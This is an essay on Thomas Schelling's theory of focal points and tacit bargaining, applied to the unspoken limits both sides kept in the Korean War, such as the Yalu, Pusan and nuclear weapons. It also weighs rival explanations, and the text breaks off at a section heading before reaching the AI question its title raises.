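# The unwritten limits of the Korean War, and whether limits on AI could be set the same way

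## The Korean War and the limits both sides kept

The Korean War lasted from 25 June 1950 to 27 July 1953. North Korea and China, with Soviet backing, fought South Korea and a United Nations force under American command. The fighting was as heavy as in many campaigns of the Second World War, but each side left alone targets it had reason to attack. American bombers did not strike the air bases just inside China, and Chinese aircraft did not strike Pusan, the port on which the UN forces depended. No treaty required either restraint. The American economist Thomas Schelling used the war to explain how enemies can come to share unwritten limits. His explanation is also relevant to whether rival powers could hold each other to a limit on artificial intelligence (AI) that no court or police force could enforce.

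### The course of the war

In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, until then a Japanese colony, at the 38th parallel. Two rival states formed, each claiming the whole peninsula. Before dawn on 25 June 1950 the North invaded. According to *Within Limits*, a US Air Force history of the war (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), the North had tanks and at least 130,000 combat troops, while the southern army had about 100,000 troops and no tanks. The UN Security Council, which the Soviet delegate was boycotting, called on member states to help the South. By mid-September the defenders held only a pocket around Pusan, in the far southeast.

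On 15 September the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed troops at Inchon, near Seoul and far behind the North Korean front. The invading army broke up. By October the UN force had fulfilled its mandate, as Ellis (2026) points out in *The United States and the Causes of War*. But Washington now wanted to unify Korea and sent its troops on towards the Yalu River, the border with China. Chinese soldiers secretly crossed the river that month and attacked in great strength in late November. They drove the UN forces back below the parallel and took Seoul in early January 1951.

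UN forces retook Seoul in March 1951. Further Chinese offensives failed that spring, the front settled near the 38th parallel, and truce talks opened in July. Both armies fought for two more years over a few miles of hills while the negotiators argued, above all about whether prisoners of war could refuse to go home. The armistice of 27 July 1953 set a demilitarised zone along the front, which crosses the parallel at an angle, but no peace treaty followed.

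President Harry Truman made the major decisions on the UN side. Gibby, in *National Policy and Military Strategy*, ranks Secretary of State Dean Acheson as Truman's most influential adviser, ahead of Secretary of Defense George Marshall and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. MacArthur commanded in the field until April 1951, when Truman dismissed him for publicly undermining the policy of negotiating an end to the war. Matthew Ridgway replaced him, and Mark Clark took over from Ridgway in 1952. Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Truman as president in January 1953.

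Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea. Mao Zedong took China into the war and put Peng Dehuai in command. China called its soldiers "volunteers", which let it fight without declaring war. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had approved Kim's invasion plan in April 1950, but only after receiving assurances that the Americans would stay out, according to Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*. Stalin died in March 1953, four months before the armistice.

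### What each side left alone

Historians call Korea a limited war, meaning one in which each side chooses not to use some weapons, or attack some targets or territory, that it could. A limited war can still be large. Korea killed more than 180,000 Chinese soldiers and left about 36,500 Americans dead or missing. Schelling compared limited war to street gangs fighting with fists and stones but leaving their knives and guns at home. Such a fight can still be savage. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, Schelling wrote that the restraint in Korea took the form of specific limitations, and that the war was "all out" within them.

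He listed the limits each side kept. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu or anywhere else in China. Its enemies did not attack American ships at sea, except with shore guns, or American bases in Japan, and they did not bomb South Korea, especially Pusan. The table adds two limits not in that passage: the Soviet Union never fought openly, and after the spring of 1951 neither side seriously tried again to conquer the other's half of the country.

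| Limit | Who kept it | What marked it | Was crossing it physically hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | The United States; also the Soviet Union, with far fewer bombs | Kind of weapon | No |
| No bombing across the Yalu into Manchuria | The United States and its allies | River and border | No, for an aircraft |
| No bombing anywhere else in China | The United States and its allies | Border alone | No, for any target within range |
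| No air attack on Pusan | China, North Korea, the Soviet Union | No clear mark: a port city far behind the front | Partly: a long flight through skies that UN fighters controlled |
| No attack on the bases in Japan | China, North Korea, the Soviet Union | Water | Partly: the sea stopped an army, but not a bomber with the range |
| No attack on ships at sea | China, North Korea, the Soviet Union | Water, beyond the reach of shore guns | Partly: the attackers would have met carrier aircraft |
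| No open Soviet combat | The Soviet Union | Nationality | No |
| No new drive to conquer the other half of Korea | Both sides, from mid-1951 | Line of latitude, roughly | Not at the parallel itself, but the armies dug in near it made any advance costly |

Americans at the time heard much more about their own half of this list. After his dismissal, MacArthur told Congress in a speech reported by Time's *The Old Soldier* that Washington had not let him destroy the bases north of the Yalu, use the Chinese Nationalist troops on Formosa (Taiwan) or blockade the Chinese coast. The other half came out in the Senate hearings on his recall, which ran from 3 May to 27 June 1951, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. When a senator complained that the Chinese were fighting all out, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that they had not used aircraft against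 the front-line troops, the supply lines and ports in Korea, the bases in Japan or the naval air forces. "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves," he said, in a passage reproduced by the website ROK Drop. Bradley was defending the administration against a popular general and had reason to stress the point. Still, he was describing attacks that had not happened, and the senators could ask other commanders about them.

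Schelling's list needs some qualification. North Korean aircraft attacked targets in South Korea in the first week of the war. Thompson and Nalty record an attempt to strafe Kimpo airfield near Seoul on 27 June 1950, and a raid on Suwon airfield the next day that destroyed or damaged three American aircraft. American fighters then wiped out the North Korean air force within weeks. The limit on bombing the South therefore describes the war after China entered much better than it describes the summer of 1950. Pusan was also exposed to attack by land, and the North Korean army spent August and part of September trying to take it.

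The American limits were also conditional. Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, an extract from the US Army's official history, describes a message that the State Department wanted the French prime minister to receive early in 1951. The message was that the United States had no plan to extend the war to China, but would bomb bases in Manchuria if large air attacks on UN troops came from them.

### How enemies settle on a limit without agreeing to one

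Schelling called this kind of process tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and mutual expectations, without an explicit agreement. One of his everyday examples is getting along with a neighbour one doesn't speak to. Suppose one neighbour stops hammering at ten each night, and after a week the other starts turning the radio off at ten. Although neither has proposed anything, each now expects quiet after ten and would take noise at eleven as deliberate.

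The two sides in Korea began meeting in July 1951 to negotiate an armistice, but the limits on bombing were already in place by then. Any understanding about the Yalu or Pusan had to rest on what each side did and how it interpreted the other's actions.

A treaty can spell out exceptions, but an unstated limit has to be one that both sides would pick out on their own. A focal point is the option that each side expects the other to expect, because it stands out from the alternatives. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, introduced the idea with a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. They may well meet at the lost-and-found counter, even if another spot is nearer or more pleasant.

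An option becomes a focal point when it is salient, meaning that it stands out to everyone concerned, for whatever reason. Round numbers are salient. Schelling remarked that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is all but begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. Nothing about the cost of building a car favours $2,500, but both people know that the round figure stands out. An option is less salient when there are others like it, so a lost-and-found counter is a good meeting place only if the store has just one. The Yalu stood out both as a river and as a national border, and Schelling called such a boundary "doubly distinctive".

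When people settle on one option and keep choosing it, they have a convention, a rule that each party keeps because it expects the others to keep it, even though another rule could have worked. Drivers in Paris, for example, keep right because the other drivers there do, but driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Schelling saw the limits in Korea as conventions in this sense, and thought that whatever authority they had came from the two sides' expectations rather than from the river or the weapon those expectations were attached to.

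The comparison with traffic is imperfect because a driver has nothing to gain from crossing to the wrong side of the road, whereas MacArthur thought he had a great deal to gain from bombing Manchuria and told Congress so. A convention between enemies has to hold against people who would break it if they could do so without retaliation. Schelling knew this and said that the risk of the enemy's response held them back. The idea of a convention therefore explains only part of the restraint in Korea.

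### A real river that stopped nobody

The 38th parallel was close to an imaginary line, since it follows no ridge or river. The Yalu is a wide river that anyone can find on a map. The limit there lacked a physical basis only in the sense that the river marked where the bombing stopped without physically preventing bombers from going further. A B-29 could cross it as easily as a field, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese soldiers crossed it on their way south.

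Bellamy (2012), in *Sanctuary in the Korean War*, draws the same distinction from a soldier's point of view. A sanctuary is territory that one side operates from and the other does not attack. Bellamy argues that for most of history, physical barriers protected sanctuaries. Napoleon's generals could not follow the Spanish guerrillas into their mountains, and in 1935 the Chinese Nationalists could not pursue Mao's army into the remote northwest. By 1950, aircraft gave the United States the means to strike the Chinese forces in Manchuria, but Washington forbade it because Truman and his advisers feared that a wider war in Asia would lead to war with the Soviet Union in Europe.

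The limit on bombing Rashin had little to do with terrain, since American bombers could reach the town as easily while it was off limits as when they bombed it. Rashin was a North Korean port with oil stores and a railyard, less than 20 miles from Soviet territory. American bombers tried to hit it through cloud in August 1950 and missed. The State Department then questioned whether a town so near the Soviet Union belonged on the target list, and the Joint Chiefs took it off. A year later, with supplies piling up in the railyard, Ridgway asked Truman for permission to bomb it, and Truman agreed. On 25 August 1951 B-29s dropped 300 tons of bombs there, and Thompson and Nalty report that 97 per cent fell inside the rail complex.

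Nuclear weapons differ physically from conventional ones, but the limit on their use did not closely follow that difference. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, an article in *Small Wars Journal*, puts the American stockpile at over 450 atomic bombs and the Soviet stockpile at 25, though other counts of these early stockpiles are lower. Using one was plainly possible, and it would have been far more destructive than an ordinary raid, since the Hiroshima bomb had released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. Yet nobody set the limit by quantity of explosive. On 16 August 1950, 98 B-29s dropped 960 tons of high explosive near the Naktong River in less than half an hour, which is close to the nominal force of a one-kiloton nuclear weapon, though spread over 27 square miles. This raid broke no limit, though a single small atomic bomb on the same fields would have.

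Nationality is the clearest case. A Soviet pilot and a Chinese pilot could fly the same aircraft from the same runway, and a shell did the same damage whoever fired it. Slantchev notes that Stalin sent Soviet pilots under extreme secrecy and that they fought. The Soviet Union therefore kept only the limit on fighting openly.

The limits on the communist side fit this description less well. To bomb Pusan or the bases in Japan, Chinese aircraft would have had to fly a long way past an air force that, in Thompson and Nalty's account, controlled the skies so firmly that the other UN forces could fight without fear of air attack. Bradley's list of things China had not done is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the American record on the Yalu. China may have chosen not to make some of those attacks, but others may have been beyond its reach.

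## Schelling's view: a limit holds because both sides expect it to hold

China may have spared Pusan partly out of weakness, but American bombers could have crossed the Yalu on any clear day. Schelling's explanation of why their orders kept them south of it began with puzzles that he tried out on small groups of people. Schelling (1957) set out the argument in a journal article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, which became the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Bernard Brodie, an older nuclear strategist, read the article before publication and replied that he had already covered much of this ground.

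Schelling's puzzles are still the best place to start. Explaining how enemies who cannot confer come to have the same restraint in mind is much harder than saying that they restrained themselves.

### The parachutists and the two commanders

Two people parachute into unfamiliar country and must meet quickly to be rescued. Each has a map and knows that the other has one too, but neither knows where the other landed, and they have no way to talk. The map shows roads, buildings, a pond, a river and a bridge. Schelling gave a similar map to eight people, and seven chose the bridge as the meeting place.

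Eight people is a small sample, and Schelling himself called his samples unscientific, but he tried enough variants to get some idea of what people were looking for. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house, so they would all have met. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. When he drew many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. A place is easier to agree on when it is the only one of its kind, as with the lost-and-found counter. If a map has three houses, two people who both decide on "a house" have only a one in three chance of meeting.

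Which choice seems obvious also depends on who is choosing. Schelling asked another group where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had arranged nothing. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this influenced their answer. People from elsewhere might have found a different place just as obvious. Similarly, an American general and a Chinese one might not agree on which limit is obvious.

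Enemies, unlike the parachutists, don't want the same thing, so Schelling built some conflict into his next set of puzzles. In one, three players are each assigned a letter, A, B or C, and each writes down the three letters in any order. If all three lists match, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. If the lists differ, nobody gets anything. Nine of the twelve A's, ten of the twelve B's and fourteen of the sixteen C's wrote ABC, even though that order gave the C's the smallest prize. A C who put his own letter first would have gained only if the other two players had happened to write the same order.

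The puzzle closest to war has two commanders, at points X and Y on a map like the parachutists'. Each wants as much land as he can get but also wants to avoid a fight. They cannot communicate, and each must send out his troops once, with orders to hold a particular line. If the lines overlap, the troops fight and both sides suffer. If the lines leave much empty ground between them, the position is unstable under the rules, and the troops clash anyway. The commanders succeed only if they choose nearly the same line.

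Of the 22 people who played X, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, as did roughly two-thirds of those who played Y. The other fifteen players, eight X's and seven Y's, drew fourteen different lines. Schelling found that one of the 56 possible pairs of an X and a Y from this group had drawn the same line.

The river was far better than any other line on the map, but if one picks an X and a Y at random, the chance that both drew it is only about four in ten. More than half the pairs would have ended up in a battle that neither commander wanted.

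The puzzle also differs from a real war in two ways. A real commander can watch where the other army stops and adjust to it, which makes a shared line easier to find. But Schelling's rules made every clash bad for both players, whereas a real commander may think he would win. The experiment is good evidence that people can often pick out the same line without talking, but it provides no evidence about whether they would keep to that line once they expected to gain by breaking it.

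Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, restates the idea using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only his own. In a game with one equilibrium, a rational player knows what to expect. The commanders' game has many, because almost any line will do if both commanders draw it, and they cannot tell from the payoffs alone which one to choose. In the focal-point effect, as Myerson defines it, anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings can draw their attention to one equilibrium. Once each expects the others to play it, each has a reason to play it too.

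### "If not here, where?"

Schelling uses haggling to explain why people stop at a line once they have found it. Suppose a negotiator has been demanding 60 per cent of some sum and comes down to 50. He can plausibly refuse to go lower. If he comes down to 49, the other party will assume that he is still sliding and will wait for 48. The extra one per cent is worth very little, but conceding it hurts him because it changes what the other party expects him to do next.

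In most bargains, there is a range of outcomes that both parties would accept rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other. So at an ordinary point in that range, a party asked for one more small concession has no good reason to refuse, and both parties know that too. At a focal point, it has at least the beginnings of a reason, which Schelling put as the question "If not here, where?" The party asking for more cannot name another point where the two would be more likely to settle.

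An army that has fallen back to a river is in the same position. Its enemy expects it to turn and fight there, and the army knows this. If it gives up the river, there may be nowhere farther back where anyone would expect it to make a stand. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push its opponent back to the bank without seeming to want the whole country. But if it crosses, the defenders have to wonder whether it will ever stop.

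Schelling applied this to the Soviet border. If Western troops had advanced five miles into the Soviet Union, the loss of ground would have been trivial, but there was no stopping place further in that both governments would have recognised. By letting the advance pass, the Soviet government would in effect have accepted that the war could spread into its territory by small steps, so it would have had to respond in some dramatic way. Western governments could work this out before they moved, so the border could restrain them even where no Soviet soldier stood guard.

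A breach, meaning an act that crosses a limit, therefore matters much more than its tactical effect alone would suggest. Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, compared the Yalu to the Rubicon, the small river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC to begin a civil war. A single raid on an airfield just north of the Yalu would have led China to expect another the next day, whereas each month without such a raid made China think one was less likely.

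### Why "no gas" could hold where "some gas" could not

Schelling thought that such limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind. An all-or-none limit forbids a whole type of act, whatever the amount. His main example, apart from Korea, was poison gas in the Second World War. The main armies fighting in Europe largely did not use it against each other, but Schelling wrote flatly that nobody used it, which overlooks Japan's use of gas in China.

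The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war, and Schelling noted that all the European participants had signed it. He did not think the signatures explained much. The protocol gave each side a rule it could keep if it wished, and only the prospect that the enemy would use gas in return enforced it.

Schelling was interested that the rule was "no gas" and not something more refined. The two sides might have permitted gas against soldiers only, or only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have treated them more equally. But if an army's enemy had adopted the defence-only rule without announcing it, gas shells would have landed among the army's attacking troops. The army could not have known whether the enemy was following a rule about defence or had simply started using gas, a question that does not arise when neither side uses any gas.

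Schelling used the example of a map with pins to make the same point about bombing. Suppose the Chinese had put a pin in a map for every American bomb. If all the pins lay south of the Yalu, they would have seen the limit at once. If the Americans had instead bombed only south of some irregular line they had drawn themselves, the Chinese would have seen the pins but not the line, and could only have puzzled over the pattern.

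The limit Schelling called "no nuclears" works in the same way. If a government allows itself ten nuclear bombs, its opponent will ask why it should stop short of eleven. If it allows them only in desperate situations, somebody has to decide which situations are desperate enough. Schelling thought that once nuclear weapons were available in principle for even a target as unusual as the bridge over the Yalu, planners would soon find a second target that was nearly as good, and then a third.

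A limit of this sort also has practical advantages. A government has to enforce it on its own forces before it can expect anything of the enemy's, and a pilot can recognise a river more easily than a line that staff officers have drawn on his chart. Keeping a weapon from troops altogether is also easier than having them observe a list of forbidden targets in the middle of a battle. Schelling pointed out that the two sides only had to accept the Yalu as a boundary, whereas a line a few miles north or south of it would have had to be proposed, and hence negotiated in some way.

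Schelling may have overstated the contrast between kind and degree. His own evidence includes numbers that served as focal points. When he asked 41 people to name any sum of money, which they would all receive if they all named the same one, 12 wrote $1,000,000. When governments negotiated over how to pay for UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product. Numbers are harder to use as limits in war because an enemy has to infer them from events, and ten bombs look the same as the first ten of a hundred. That difficulty largely disappears when the parties can talk and write down what they have agreed, as they did over UNRRA. Schelling accepted this when he wrote that negotiators with enough time and enough lawyers could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere.

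The example of gas has another weakness. A reader commenting on the extracts from *Arms and Influence* on Isegoria argues that artillery commanders did not much want gas shells, because the shells depended on the weather and took up space that ordinary high explosive could fill. The reader cites only a Soviet artillery manual from the 1930s, which is thin evidence, but the objection is sensible. If an army has little use for a weapon, that alone can explain why it did not use it, without any shared expectation. Gas can support Schelling's theory only to the extent that somebody wanted to use it and held back.

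### Where a limit gets its authority

A limit usually has to coincide with something distinctive for the two sides to find it. But in an appendix on nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that "the authority is in the expectations themselves".

Myerson uses an example to show that an expectation can have authority with nothing else behind it. People on an imaginary island meet in pairs every day, and both people in each pair want the same piece of property. Each can claim it or defer. If one claims and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything.

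Suppose that everybody on the island regards one of the two as the owner. The other person expects the owner to claim. He would get 0 by deferring and lose 1 by claiming, so he defers. The owner expects this, so he claims. Ownership holds without guards or a court. If the islanders had regarded the other person as the owner, that would have held just as well. If they have no shared view about ownership, the remaining equilibrium is for each to claim at random nine times in ten, and they fight so often that each gets an average of 0. The convention is therefore worth 9 a day to each pair of islanders, all of which goes to the owner.

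This depends on fighting having a lower payoff than deferring. If the non-owner could expect to gain 1 from a fight, he would claim the property whatever the islanders thought, and ownership would collapse.

Schelling wrote his appendix against people who held that a small nuclear weapon was just another weapon. By the late 1950s the United States was developing nuclear depth charges, nuclear air-to-air rockets, and warheads small enough for ground troops. These people argued that such a weapon, used precisely, was a form of artillery, and that firing one need not raise any question about the limits of a war. Schelling accepted almost all of the premise but denied that the conclusion followed, because the argument was based only on what the weapons did to their targets and left out how enemies come to recognise limits.

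Schelling pointed out that nobody reasons this way about nationality or borders. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, but governments would have treated an attack on the two very differently. No law obliged the Soviet Union to treat a shallow incursion as a new kind of war, or China to retaliate if American troops crossed the Yalu, so Schelling did not accept that the legal status of borders set them apart from the nuclear distinction. Some distinctions that had mattered a great deal had no basis in law. The United States gave France equipment for its war in Indochina but no soldiers, and everyone understood the difference, even though an economist could have shown that equipment and soldiers are partly interchangeable.

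In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling went further and wrote that there was no physical or military reason to treat a nuclear explosion differently from an explosion of TNT. This is too strong, because nuclear weapons release radiation and the largest can do things no TNT bomb could. But he needs only the weaker claim that nuclear weapons vary so much in size and use that the smallest has more in common with a heavy conventional raid than with the largest nuclear bomb. If physical effects determined the limit, it should fall somewhere in the middle of the nuclear range, with small weapons permitted, but in Korea the limit ruled out all nuclear weapons.

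Engineers can build a nuclear weapon of any size and deliver it in any number of ways, so no particular size or method is a natural place to stop, and this makes a limit of zero stand out more. To test this, Schelling suggested asking a group of people to each write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting one another. They may mention size, targets, warning, frequency or anything else, and may also choose no limit or a complete ban. They win a prize if all their limits agree. He predicted that people who chose simple all-or-none limits would find partners and that the rest would find few or none. He gave no results for this test, so this remains a prediction, although it is in line with what happened to the commanders who ignored the river.

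If the limit's authority comes from expectations, people can strengthen or weaken it without changing any weapons. Schelling remarked that bows and arrows also kill and maim, but nobody bans them, because everyone expects soldiers to use them when it suits them. Nuclear weapons already had a tradition of non-use, an expectation that nobody would use them, which grew stronger with each year without use. He thought that negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests would reinforce this tradition, and that a programme of moving earth with nuclear explosives, especially in poor countries, would weaken it. He presented both as options, and said the choice depended on whether one saw the distinction between nuclear and other weapons as an asset or a nuisance.

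Shared belief can give a limit force even among people who think the limit is irrational. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling supposed that everyone believes a war becomes more dangerous once the first nuclear weapon goes off, and expects everyone else to believe it. Leaders would then hesitate to authorise that weapon, whatever the reason for the belief. If one of them did authorise it, both sides would be watching for rapid escalation, and their watchfulness could cause it.

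A limit that rests on shared expectation is also fragile, because breaking it once can weaken the expectation. Schelling doubted that the expectation against nuclear weapons would be nearly as strong in the next war if one side had used them in the last one.

### What a breach puts at risk

A government considering a breach has to ask what would come after it. Schelling's answer was that a limit holds partly because each side doubts that the two of them could find another. He wrote no formula for this. Myerson (2009) observes that Schelling preferred to teach through particular cases and left general mathematical theories to others. A simple calculation makes the logic clearer, though its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Schelling or from the war.

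Suppose that bombing across a river would bring a military gain of 2. With probability p, the two sides quickly find a new limit and nothing worse happens. Otherwise the war widens, for a loss of 10. The expected loss from the breach is therefore (1 − p) × 10, and the breach is worthwhile only if this is less than 2.

| Chance of quickly finding a new limit (p) | Expected cost of a wider war, (1 − p) × 10 | Gain of 2 minus that cost |
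|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | +1: the breach pays |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0: no difference |
| 0.5 | 5 | −3: the breach does not pay |

The gain from the bombing and the loss from a wider war are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how confident the government is that the fighting will settle down again at some new line. The government bombs if it is 90 per cent confident, but stays on its own side of the river if it is only 50 per cent confident.

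Anything that makes a new limit easier to find therefore also makes it more tempting to break the present one. Schelling recommended that rivals keep channels of communication open and think in advance about mediators, because in a nuclear war they might have only a brief moment to settle on a limit. But he also saw why a government might refuse. The United States would be readier to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons if it was confident that the exchange would stay limited, and Moscow could keep that confidence low by declining to discuss limits. He compared this to two people in an aeroplane, one of whom will fly carelessly if he is sure that they can find each other after baling out, so the other has a reason not to discuss where they would meet.

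The calculation assumes that the first side loses nothing when a new limit is set, but the enemy might accept one only after taking some liberty of its own, such as bombing Pusan. If the first side loses 1.5 from that reply, the breach is no longer worthwhile even at p = 0.9, because the gain of 2 is less than the expected loss of 1 from the wider war plus 1.35 from the reply. The calculation also omits Schelling's worry that breaking one rule would weaken the others, by showing that nobody could take their authority for granted, and that the damage would carry over into later wars.

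The gain can also rise above 2. For an army on the point of defeat it might be 6, which would make the breach worthwhile at p = 0.5. Schelling thought that a side might prefer a limited defeat to being the first to break the rules, but he offered this only as a possibility. An enemy that does not notice the breach has no reason to revise its expectations, so the risk on the right-hand side of the comparison may never arise. Each government also has to guess p, and much of that guess is about what the other government is guessing.

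The example also shows how much the limit depends on ordinary fear of a wider war. If the loss from a wider war were 1 instead of 10, breaking the limit would be worthwhile at every value of p, however clearly the river stood out.

### Limits that nobody finds, and limits that are unfair

Schelling did not think he had shown that the next war would stay limited. He wrote that his analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability", and that two facts, the limits in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War, were better evidence on whether limited war was possible than all of his reasoning. He hoped to offer a better idea of where the terms of an unspoken agreement were likely to lie. Korea cannot be a very severe test of his theory, because he already knew about the war when he developed it.

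Schelling described several ways the search for a limit could fail. The first attempt might go wrong and spoil the chances of a second. Twelve hours of confusion about how to reach the enemy's government might be enough to lose control of a nuclear war. He was particularly doubtful about retaliating by a method and at a place of one's own choosing. A local attack at least marks out an area that both sides may come to treat as the boundary of the war. A reply somewhere else discards that boundary, and the victim has to work out what the new one is supposed to be.

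Schelling did not claim that the limits would be fair. In one version of the parachute puzzle, one player knew where both had landed and the other knew only his own position. Nearly all the better-informed players accepted that they would have to walk the whole way, and most of the others waited for them. Knowing less was an advantage because the less-informed player's position was the only meeting place both players could identify.

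Small changes in presentation could also shift the burden from one person to another. Schelling told pairs of players that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and that they had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax evenly, which cost the poorer player another $2.50. The incomes were the same, but the extra information had made the proportional answer less obvious.

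Schelling concluded that much of the skill in bargaining lies in arranging the problem beforehand so that the obvious answer is the one that suits you. That answer may be unreasonable in other respects and still be the only one both sides can find. He noted that even an equal split is not particularly fair when the argument is over a kidnapper's ransom.

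## The rival views: fear, lack of means and moral revulsion

Schelling's account requires each government to pay attention to what the other expects. But each side in Korea could have held back for its own reasons, without any shared idea of where to stop. Washington may have spared Manchuria because it feared a war with the Soviet Union, and China may have spared Pusan because its aircraft could not get there. Truman may also have ruled out the atomic bomb because the thought of using it again appalled him.

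### Each side had its own reasons

In 1951 General Bradley said publicly that fighting China would be "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". He was worried about the Soviet Union and most wanted to defend Europe. A government that thinks this way has enough reason not to bomb Manchuria, whether or not China bombs Pusan.

Bellamy attributes the sanctuary in Manchuria to the priority Washington gave Europe, and also explains why the restrictions caused so little trouble at first. In the summer of 1950, American commanders could drive back the invasion without attacking China. The restrictions hardly changed after that, but they became an obstacle once Washington decided to unify Korea and China entered the war, because commanders could no longer achieve Washington's aims in Korea without endangering its aims in Europe.

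According to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988), the same priorities affected thinking about nuclear weapons. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could hit American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. But Dingman describes the American advantage as "qualified". Air force planners thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission, and when the war began the air force had no nuclear-capable aircraft outside the continental United States. Even in early 1953 some members of Congress feared that using bombs in Korea would leave too few to deter the Soviet Union elsewhere.

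In July 1950 Bradley suggested making atomic weapons available to MacArthur, and the Joint Chiefs set the idea aside. They doubted MacArthur's judgment, didn't want Korea to displace Europe as the priority, and hesitated to use the bomb where it might not be decisive. None of these reasons depends on what the enemy would recognise as a limit.

American leaders also worried about their allies. State Department officials concluded in November 1950 that if the United States used the bomb, it would lose unity at the UN and respect in Asia, and might end up at war with China, and that the military gain would not make up for this. In January 1951 Acheson told the National Security Council that threatening to use the bomb would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets. Eisenhower made similar arguments in May 1953. He said the United States "desperately" needed its European allies,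 and a week later he raised the danger of Soviet attacks on Japan, a fear that Dingman thinks had also restrained Truman.

These people thought the loss from a wider war would be enormous. Suppose it were 100 in the earlier calculation instead of 10. Even a government that was 90 per cent confident of finding a new limit would then face an expected loss of 10, against a gain of 2 from the bombing. It would stay south of the river whether or not the river stood out.

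However, the fear of Soviet intervention may not have stayed constant. In *The Wrong War*, Foot (1985) argues that the debate in Washington about expanding the war was much longer and fiercer than earlier accounts had suggested. She also finds that many American officials came to see Soviet support for China as limited. If fear of Soviet intervention was the main restraint, it should have weakened as they reached that conclusion.

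Stalin wanted to keep the war small because he feared a direct clash with the United States and the Soviet economy was still recovering from the Second World War. In *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War*, Zhang (2002) reports that Moscow agreed to equip 16 Chinese divisions in 1951 but had delivered enough for only four by April 1952. Zhang argues that the burden of supplying equipment played a vital part in Soviet decisions, because a bigger war would have given China and North Korea grounds to ask for more.

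This view is hard to separate from Schelling's, since he also thought that fear of a wider war held both sides back. The two views differ on how Washington would have responded to a breach. Suppose Chinese bombers had raided Pusan once. On Schelling's account, the raid would have damaged an understanding between the two sides, and Washington would have had less reason to keep to it. But if Washington was holding back only out of fear of the Soviet Union, the raid would not have reduced that fear, and American bombers might well have stayed south of the Yalu.

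### What China could not do

The second rival view is that the communist side lacked the means to attack the targets Bradley credited it with sparing.

When China entered the war in October 1950, its air force had about 200 combat aircraft and its pilots needed more training. Even so, according to Zhang, Mao approved a plan on 4 December 1950 to send fighters, bombers and ground-attack aircraft into Korea to attack UN troops in direct support of Peng's armies. The planners hoped to have about 360 aircraft ready by mid-April 1951. So at that stage China was not observing any unspoken rule against bombing troops at the front.

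The plan failed for lack of airfields. The MiG-15 fighter and the Il-10 attack aircraft had short ranges, so they needed runways inside Korea, and American aircraft could bomb any runway that China tried to build there. Mao complained to Stalin on 1 March 1951 that he had not found one usable airfield in Korea and could not build any without an air force to protect the builders.

The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had estimated that four airfields would take 96,000 person-days of work. The construction programme used about two million. UN aircraft attacked the fields 72 times. When workers finished the last one in late July, the Chinese realised that their bases in China were too far away to support it. In August Peng dropped an offensive for which he had wanted 22 regiments of aircraft, and in December Beijing gave up on supporting its troops from the air.

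From then on China's fighters flew only from its own side of the Yalu, and could reach no more than about 150 miles from their bases. Seoul is roughly 225 miles from Andong, the main Chinese base on the river, and Pusan is more than 400. Bombers could fly further, but beyond the MiGs' range they would have faced the UN's fighters without an escort. China was also reluctant to lose the few aircraft it had. Zhou said China could bear the loss of a million soldiers but would not sacrifice its new air force.

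Zhang supplies most of this evidence for lack of means, but he writes that the greatest restriction came from political considerations in Moscow and Beijing. Chinese leaders seemed to know that Washington had put targets north of the Yalu off limits, and "in a reciprocal fashion" they kept their own aircraft on the defensive and away from the UN's bases south of the 38th parallel. In the spring of 1951 they had assigned two bomber divisions to the war, with the airfields at Seoul among the targets, but they gradually released them after March 1952. Stalin also opposed using Chinese bombers against the South because he feared escalation.

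Lack of means therefore explains why China spared Pusan better than it explains why China spared Seoul. It does not explain the American limits at all.

### A weapon that people came to think wrong

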